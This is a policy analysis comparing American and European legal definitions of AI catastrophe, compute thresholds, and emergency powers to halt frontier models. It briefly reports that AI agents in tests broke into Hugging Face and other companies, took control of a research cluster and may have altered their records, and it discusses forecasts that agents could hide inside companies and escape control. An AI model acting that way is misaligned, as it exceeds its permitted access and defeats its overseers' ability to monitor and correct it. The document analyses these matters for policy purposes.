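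Investigators also need more access. OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to the period 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents gained control of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, and Cotra says the investigators can't rule out that agents altered their records after 13 July. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, because without that access they can describe bad behaviour but will struggle to find its cause.

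Cotra's forecast for February will be hard to check. She predicts that agents will be able to hide inside a company, so finding no hidden agents would be consistent with both her view and her critics'.

### Waiting for evidence

In 2024, researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily, because a law aimed at a poorly understood danger may do more harm than good. They also wanted governments to help produce that evidence through research on marginal risk, greater transparency and early-warning systems.

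Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose much of what the public learns about their models, and researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than new ones. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence. The paper's 15 goals include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

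The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both would support most reporting duties. They differ on what a lack of evidence means. Bommasani and his colleagues see it as a reason to hold back from strong measures, while Casper and his co-authors suspect it often means that nobody has looked, or that those who looked have kept quiet.

The events of 2026 strongly support Casper's side on this point. Claude models had been breaking into other companies during tests since April, and some OpenAI staff had already seen their agents reach the internet, but in June legislators still had no public evidence of such break-ins. The public found out because Hugging Face caught an intruder and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic searched its records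 only after OpenAI had come forward. A duty to look for and report such incidents might have revealed the problem months earlier.

This is a good case for rules that produce evidence, but it doesn't extend easily to a ban. The early warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels proved right, but some other warnings have not. Congress required a health warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after it caused cancer in rats, and dropped the requirement in 2000, when scientists had concluded that the finding did not apply to people. A warning label is easy to remove, but three years without a medical technology would be much harder to make up for, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before imposing such a ban.

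### How events move legislators

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its models were behind the attack, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on the AI Kill Switch Act, the House's emergency shutdown bill, in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the attack probably explains the bill's timing better than its contents. The public learned how many agents had taken part and what they were trying to do only five weeks later.

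A shutdown power would have been of little use in July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on the 19th, and the company connected the alert to the break-in on the 20th. Until then no official could have known which company to order to stop, and by then OpenAI had begun stopping the tests itself. A shutdown order might matter in a future case where a company refuses to stop or can't regain control. But the July attack is better evidence for monitoring and prompt reporting, without which officials wouldn't know when to use an emergency power or against whom.

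Burnham's response to the pensions attack shows a similar mismatch. He ordered a review of cyber defences across government, which fits the event. But he also used the attack to argue that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will seek an international agreement on that principle, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The article also reports the National Cyber Security Centre's finding that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses, and that AI let attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost but gave them no new abilities. If the pensions attack was like these, people controlled the AI and used it to commit a crime. Repairing old government systems would do more to prevent such attacks than an agreement on human control, and ministers had already admitted in January that they could not fix all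 the known weaknesses by 2030.

The larger danger is that legislators prepare for the last incident and neglect a worse one. A break-in leaves records and a victim who complains, but if someone uses a model to help design a pathogen, the public may notice nothing until people fall ill. People may also slowly lose competence without any single event that a newspaper could report. Breakthrough Journal similarly complains that alarm about rogue agents has drawn attention away from the ways people might misuse AI.

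Still, the attention to cyberattacks is partly justified, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected them to be among the most likely causes of a large AI disaster. But two bad months in computer security should not decide how much money and parliamentary time goes to biology. A government could guard against this by ranking the threats on a fixed schedule and requiring ministers to say which estimates each incident has changed. The July attack, for example, should raise estimates of how often AI agents escape from tests, but it is almost no evidence about whether a novice can grow a virus.

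## Definitions of catastrophe in law

Officials could revise a ranking of threats every year, but a statutory definition stays the same until legislators amend it. American lawmakers have rewritten their definition of an AI catastrophe several times since 2024. Changes to the wording around the casualty figure have also determined which disasters count, though the figure itself gets most of the attention.

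### The texts compared

California's legislature passed an early bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed its milder successor, SB 53. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with amendments that brought it close to California's law. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026, and Lori Trahan cosponsors it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

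| Text | Harm | Required cause | Training compute | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Certain weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, or comparably grave harm | Above 10^26, at a cost of over $100 million | Safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Help with certain weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, escape from control | Above 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
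| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Certain weapons, unsupervised crimes | Above 10^26, at a cost of over $100 million | Safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk | Replaced by the amended text |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Same as SB 53, plus registration and faster reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
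| Risk Evaluation Act (federal) | "Adverse AI incidents", including erosion of civil liberties | A broad list, from loss of control to attacks by foreign adversaries | Above 10^26 | Federal testing before release | Proposed |
| Frontier Act (federal) | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus help with cyberweapons | Above 10^26 | Publish a framework, annual audit, outside assessment of the largest developers | Proposed |
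| Anthropic's draft (federal) | Same figures as SB 53, if the risk is imminent | Biological weapon, cyberattack, escape from control | Very large models | Testing and outside evaluation | Private draft |
| AI Act (European Union) | "Systemic risk", with no casualty figure | A general-purpose model's most advanced capabilities | Presumed above 10^25 | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties on these models began in August 2025 |

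CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and counts Illinois's SB 315 as part of it. Illinois will also require the annual audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, officials would have to decide whether a model is a superintelligence rather than estimate how many people it might kill.

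None of the federal proposals has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress acts, federal law may displace the state definitions. The Frontier Act's sponsors want uniform national standards, and Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft, so its wording is known only from press accounts.

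### How 100 people became 50

SB 1047 covered "mass casualties" without specifying a number. In the RAISE Act, New York's legislators set the number at 100 people dead or seriously injured and doubled SB 1047's damage figure to $1 billion. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 used nearly the same figures. In its analysis of the bill that month, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the high threshold because it would capture "only the most dire situations". That argument supports a high number, but it would justify a threshold of 1,000 people as well as 100.

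By September the threshold was more than 50 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. Lowering the casualty figure widens the bill, so it is not on that list, and the committee's September analysis gives no reason for the change. It may have been a concession to supporters who were losing on other provisions, but that is a guess. Britain's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but the analysis does not connect the two.

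Other lawmakers then copied the threshold of 50. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that the amended New York law and SB 53 define catastrophic risk identically. The Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft use the same figures. A shared definition lets companies run one assessment instead of several. But because the four texts borrow from one another, their agreement doesn't show that four groups independently judged 50 to be the right threshold.

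### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the specified harm. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds.

"Foreseeable" means that the state can act before anyone is hurt, as long as a developer could have anticipated the danger. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but it has no numerical definition. Lawyers could disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a deadly attack is material or negligible. Since developers write the thresholds in their own frameworks, in practice they will be the first to decide what "material" means.

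A model can "materially contribute" to a disaster without being its main cause. Its advice to terrorists who already have money and a trained chemist still counts if it made a real difference. New York's legislators originally set a test that was harder to meet. Gluck notes that their earlier wording required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. A company could have argued that an attack is never a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot, since hardly any of its users are terrorists, but Hochul's amendments removed that defence.

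The clause covers storing a model as well as developing, using or deploying it, so it can apply to a model that the company has never released. The value of shares doesn't count as property, though, so if an AI system started a panic that took $500 billion off the stock market, the fall in prices alone would not be a catastrophe. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of equipment could be one.

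The final law covers harm from a "single incident", while the July version of the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose an AI system commits 2,000 frauds, each taking $1 million from a different company. Under the July wording, the state could have counted them as one scheme that took $2 billion. Under the final wording, each fraud is probably a separate incident, far below the threshold. Halving the casualty figure brought some smaller attacks within the law, but deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" excluded harms that reach the threshold only when separate incidents are added together.

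The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The July draft of California's law covered cyberattacks that a model only assisted. The final law requires the model to act without meaningful oversight, so its definition excludes an attack in which human hackers use a model to shut down a hospital network, even if 60 patients die. It probably also excludes a fatal error by a model running a power grid, even one that kills 60 people, because the model has neither built a weapon nor escaped control, and an accident is not murder or assault. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought cyberattacks and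 errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely sources of a large AI disaster, so the definition misses many of the events that forecasters most expect.

The comparison with human crimes is also hard to apply, because whether a killing is murder depends largely on what the killer intended or knew. Lawyers would have to work out what intent and knowledge mean for software.

Legislators added several exclusions, including one for information that is already public in a substantially similar form, which is the law's version of marginal risk. While amending the bill, they drew on advice from experts whom Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. Those experts had told policymakers to concentrate on dangers beyond those society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The public source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a company cannot excuse its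 model by pointing to a rival's. The phrase "substantially similar" is still open to argument. The facts that a model gives a novice might all be public but scattered across 200 papers, and the danger may come from the model putting them in order.

Small differences between the American definitions lead to different answers about the same event:

| Would a serious risk of this event count? | SB 53 | Frontier Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
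|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes, if the help was not publicly available | No |
| Human hackers build a cyberweapon with a model's help, and 60 patients die | No | Yes, if the help was not publicly available | Probably |
| A model running a power grid makes an error that kills 60 people | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes, if imminent |
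| An AI system commits 2,000 separate frauds of $1 million each | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Anthropic's draft leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and would apply only to imminent risks. These limits may be reasonable in a bill that would let a judge halt a model. But they are one reason to agree with Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "weaker" than the Frontier Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Frontier Act's definition of an "imminent catastrophic risk" covers any that is "present or impending". This is looser than it sounds, because a foreseeable risk can be present for years before the harm is close.

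### "Acceptable levels" in the Frontier Act

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Neither prohibition became law. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act set no limit of their own on catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would restore a standard for the largest developers, which it defines as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed outside assessors would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

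A model passes if its expected benefit, *B*, is greater than *p* × *H*, the probability of the catastrophe times the harm it would do. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. If each death is valued at $13 million, the expected loss is $13 billion a year, so the model passes. Yet if the British limit were extended to a million deaths in the simplest way, this risk would be about 100,000 times the limit.

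Suppose, too, that a $10 million safeguard would halve the danger, preventing $6.5 billion in expected losses every year. Read literally, the Frontier Act's definition doesn't require the company to buy it, because the model's total benefits already outweigh its total risk. Ordinary American negligence law is stricter on this point because it applies to each additional safeguard separately. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

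The test also allows more danger as models become more useful. A system expected to bring $1 trillion a year in benefits could pass with up to a one in 13 chance each year of killing a million people. Some will accept this because the same system might cure diseases that kill more than a million people a year. But the people who might die are not necessarily the people who benefit, and anyone who finds the argument from consent persuasive will object to weighing some people's deaths against other people's benefits.

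The test seems to count all of a model's anticipated benefits, however small or scattered, but it counts only the harms that the bill defines as catastrophic risks. If a model caused 2,000 separate frauds, the test would count its benefits to honest customers but not the frauds. The definition also sets no baseline for measuring the benefits. If an older, safer model would provide $19 billion of the $20 billion, the new model adds only $1 billion measured against that model, and it fails the test.

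Even so, an explicit standard has advantages over none. The Frontier Act's definition includes the benefits lost when a model is withheld, and an assessor who applied it would have to estimate both danger and benefit instead of describing a company's procedures. Most of the objections would be met if the bill counted only the benefits that a safer alternative would not provide, and required any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the danger it removes. These changes would bring the bill close to the British rule for risks that are tolerable but not negligible.

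### Compute thresholds as a filter

These definitions apply only to models within a law's scope, which nearly all the American texts determine by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 53 and the Frontier Act count later training as well as the original run, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

The expert group that Newsom appointed published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group advised lawmakers to match each threshold to its purpose rather than rely on one for everything. It compared possible thresholds by how early anyone can determine whether a model crosses them, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

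Compute meets these criteria well if the aim is to find models worth examining. The data centre's operator can confirm a company's compute figure, and a university laboratory or small start-up can tell at once that the law does not apply to it. But if the aim is to protect people from a faulty product, the number of users may be a better guide. Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires testing it.

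Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. People can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, which a measure of training compute doesn't count. She thought governments had not justified the numbers they chose, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

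DeepSeek-V3, a model released by a Chinese developer in December 2024, was among the best open models of its day but fell below both the European and American thresholds for training compute. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

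A fixed compute threshold also becomes less suitable each year as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds annually, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The American laws would cover neither of those later models. Lawmakers have mostly made the definitions hard to change. In California, a state agency can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Frontier Act instructs an official to keep the threshold in line with catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient methods, but lets that official only raise it,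 even though it would need to be lowered if efficiency made smaller models dangerous.

The standard reply to Hooker, that a filter need not be accurate because closer examination comes later, holds only for harmless models that the filter catches by mistake. Their developers lose some time and money, but nobody examines the dangerous models that the filter misses. European officials can designate a model below 10^25 based on its abilities, its number of users and other factors, and a scientific panel can alert them to one they have overlooked. SB 53 provides no way to add smaller models, so its 10^26 threshold, though a sensible way to start, permanently exempts them.

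Thresholds based on money create another gap. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, although the California experts had warned against generic company-size thresholds. Business groups opposed to the bill used that warning, and DeepSeek's example, to argue that the law should regulate models according to their risk instead. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The Frontier Act would require both high revenue and high spending, so a company that spent $5 billion on a powerful system but sold nothing would escape most of its duties. The framework behind Anthropic's draft avoids this by covering developers that pass either a revenue or a spending threshold.

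### Harm without a single incident

The committee's September analysis of SB 53 discusses propaganda, job losses, mass persuasion and the danger that a few people could use powerful systems to suppress dissent. None of these is a catastrophic risk under the law unless it leads to one of the listed incidents.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) why this could matter even to someone who cares only about the worst outcomes. She distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption each weaken a society a little and make one another worse, until the society collapses after a shock it could once have survived. An investigator might then blame the final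 shock, although most of the damage happened earlier. SB 53 could apply to that shock if a model caused it in one of the three listed ways, but not to the years of weakening before it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. States that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since a government that doesn't depend on its taxpayers can more easily ignore them. Every AI system in this scenario might do exactly what its owner asked, so the clause on escaping control would never apply.

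Both arguments are harder to test than a claim about a cyberattack, because slow changes have many causes and people may notice them and respond through elections, unions and courts. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a law about individual developers may be the wrong tool, because no single company's model would be responsible. Taxes, labour law or limits on automated government decisions might do more. Legislators have handled accumulating harm before, though. Air pollution kills people through millions of small emissions, and regulators cap total emissions and divide the allowance among the sources. Nobody has proposed a comparable measure of lost human influence, and without one it is hard to see what a legal threshold would be.

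Some accumulating harms are much easier to count. If an AI system misread scans in 100 hospitals and caused two deaths a year in each, 200 people would die annually, four times the casualty figure in SB 53. But no single incident would have killed 50 people, and the system would not have done any of the three things the law lists. Medical regulators could act, but SB 53 would not require the model's developer to report the deaths.

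### Lawful acts of government, and Europe's bans

SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. California had a good constitutional reason, since a state generally can't regulate federal operations. The Frontier Act contains the same exclusion, but that reason doesn't apply to it because Congress can regulate federal agencies. Its drafters may have wanted to keep military operations out of a consumer safety law, since a lawful air strike planned with AI could easily kill more than 50 people. But the exclusion covers every federal agency. If Congress or the courts allowed an agency to use a frontier model to monitor every citizen's messages, that use would not count as a catastrophic risk under the Act, however much harm followed. This is a large omission, because people who fear concentrated power most often fear it in the hands of governments.

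The European Union's AI Act protects people's rights as well as their safety. It bans certain practices outright, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, using AI to infer the emotions of workers and pupils. These bans require no minimum number of casualties, so an employer who uses an emotion-reading system on one worker can break the law even if nobody suffers a measurable loss. They are based on the idea that treating a person in certain ways is wrong in itself, regardless of the total harm or any benefit.

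The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole if those effects can spread at scale. Developers may sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The first three are close to California's list, so the two systems differ less over the most advanced models than their definitions suggest. The AI Act leaves a large gap by excluding AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

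A comparably broad federal bill, proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department study incidents including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Developers would have to submit their models for testing before release or pay $1 million a day.

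### The case for a narrow definition

That bill also shows why many people prefer a narrow definition. Almost any useful AI product will put somebody out of work, so an official with power over releases could find a threat to "healthy labor markets" whenever it suited the government. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". A company can at least try to assess whether its model might help someone kill 50 people with a chemical weapon, but it would have much more trouble showing that its model will not erode economic competition.

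Existing law also deals with many of the excluded harms. A job applicant who suffers discrimination can sue for compensation, whether the employer used an AI system or a human manager. Lawsuits work badly for a disaster that does more damage than the company could pay for, or leaves nobody to sue. That is a good reason to have a special law for catastrophes and leave most other harms to ordinary law, provided that ordinary law covers them. It may offer no remedy for surveillance that a legislature has authorised, or for a slow loss of political influence.

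Politics also affects how laws define catastrophe. California's SB 53 passed after its sponsors repeatedly narrowed it; an earlier bill with heavier duties, SB 1047, had failed. Business groups still complained that phrases in SB 53 such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective. A broader definition might have kept the bill from passing.

The arguments for a narrow definition are strongest for powers to stop a model and much weaker for duties to report. California uses the same definition of catastrophe to decide what developers must assess, what many of their reports are about and which dangers its whistleblower rules cover. The state's experts had advised matching each threshold to its purpose, and that advice applies equally well to definitions of harm. A legislature could keep the 50-casualty threshold and the list of causes for orders that halt a model, and still require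 developers to report 200 deaths scattered across hospitals.

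## Who decides that the line has been crossed

In the United States, the company that built a model usually decides whether it meets these definitions. California requires its largest developers to publish their thresholds, but each developer's own staff run the tests and its own executives interpret the results, as OpenAI's did with Astra. Officials have gained some power over the decision since June 2026, but most of the further powers that legislators have proposed have not become law.

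### Who can decide now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, decide which models are "covered frontier models". According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the order gave officials 60 days to devise a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so the director can declare that a model has crossed the threshold but can't use the scheme to delay its release.

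Industry pressure helped make the order this weak. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts that the White House invited executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it after an overnight campaign by people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the final version gives companies significant influence over which models it covers. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release.

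Classifying the benchmark makes sense because a published test of hacking ability would show developers what to train for. But the secrecy also means that if the director designates one company's model and passes a rival's, outsiders can't tell whether both faced the same standard. Because of this secrecy, the National Law Review expects many questions about the order to remain publicly unanswered. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not published the voluntary framework either, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could teach a novice to grow a virus might not reach the threshold.

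On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. It used an export-control directive to call on Anthropic to suspend some access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls temporarily blocked access to the new models. Congress designed export controls mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and they do not define how dangerous an AI model must be to justify restricting it. American officials have therefore restricted frontier models without any law that tells them when to do so.

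The European Commission has the clearest legal power of this kind. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the danger. It can also ask a developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. But the Commission can't stop an American company from using the model internally in California or selling it in Brazil.

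State governors also have emergency powers, although legislators wrote many of the statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that these statutes often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, many governors can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor might order an AI company to shut down a data centre in the state, but the company could probably run its model from another state.

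The White House accord of September 2026 leaves the decision to companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, who has encouraged the industry's "self-policing", according to the Associated Press. The accord relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a model too dangerous can't make the company stop. Nvidia is also an awkward signatory, because the other companies would need fewer of its chips if they slowed down.

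### The emergency order in the Frontier Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte's Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The procedure might begin with a private assessor, which the government would license and the largest developers would have to hire. If the assessor concluded that gaps in a model's safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

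Suppose an assessor reaches this conclusion on 1 March and reports it on 4 March, and the Secretary issues a provisional order the same day. The Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists to issue this order. The Secretary should normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time.

The developer then has ten days, until 14 March, to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 13 April to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the official who issued the order judges whether it was justified.

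The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 18 April, so the Secretary has five days after the decision to replace it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, until mid-July in this example, and requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary can renew the order as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

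A judge could consider whether the evidence justified the order only after the final order was issued. Before then, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the emergency power or to the Secretary's authority. Once the order was final, a developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge mainly asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave sensible reasons. The developer would have to obey in the meantime unless the judge suspended the order. Each violation could cost it up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke the order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

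The bill sets no probability threshold for an imminent catastrophic risk. Two Secretaries could accept the same estimate that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing mass deaths, and one might stop the model while the other called the danger remote and did nothing. A judge would probably uphold the decision to stop the model if it were carefully reasoned, and the decision to do nothing would probably never reach a court. Published assessment methods would make these decisions more consistent. If the Secretary has published any, the bill requires a technical assessment that applies them before the written finding is made, but the section on emergency orders doesn't require the Secretary to publish any.

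The U.S. House of Representatives bill does limit the harm from a mistaken order. An order can apply to particular users or uses, or only while certain safeguards are missing, so the Secretary could suspend a model's hacking abilities without cutting off its medical users. The Secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, and the public would see final orders, with some redactions. But the Secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order that lapses, so a company could be shut down for six weeks without the public learning why.

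According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another export-control directive on that ground would be unenforceable. This would protect companies from improvised orders, though officials might avoid the limits by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model from a hostile government.

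### Rival powers to stop a model

Other proposals give the decision to different people and let them act at different times:

| Proposal | Who decides | When they could act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
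| Senate draft | The government, with its exact powers still under discussion in September | On judging a model unsafe to release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department | On finding an imminent risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A federal agency that does not yet exist | Advanced development would pause until Congress created the agency |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Roll Call reports that failing to meet the kill-switch requirement would carry a penalty of up to $2 million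 a day, a tenth of the maximum for defying an order.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes the bill's triggers. The harm trigger's threshold of 10 deaths is about a fifth of the Frontier Act's, but the deaths must already have happened. Only the loss-of-control trigger would let officials act before anyone was hurt. As reported, the harm trigger covers unintended conduct, so it might not apply if terrorists used a model that did what they asked. An order under the Frontier Act could come earlier and cover such an attack, but the Secretary would have to justify it with a prediction.

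If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. Under the Frontier Act, another law can authorise a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly refers to the Act's emergency procedure. Homeland Security might therefore order a shutdown that a court would refuse to enforce, so Congress would have to decide which department was in charge.

A draft bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text by mid-September. In November, Democrats won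 majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Thune and Cruz are Republicans, so they will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

House Democrats have stricter proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Rep. Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing more capable AI) until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties. Khanna also supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Officials would have a lot of discretion over how to combine these criteria, and the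 models that attacked Hugging Face would already qualify if breaking into a secured system were enough by itself.

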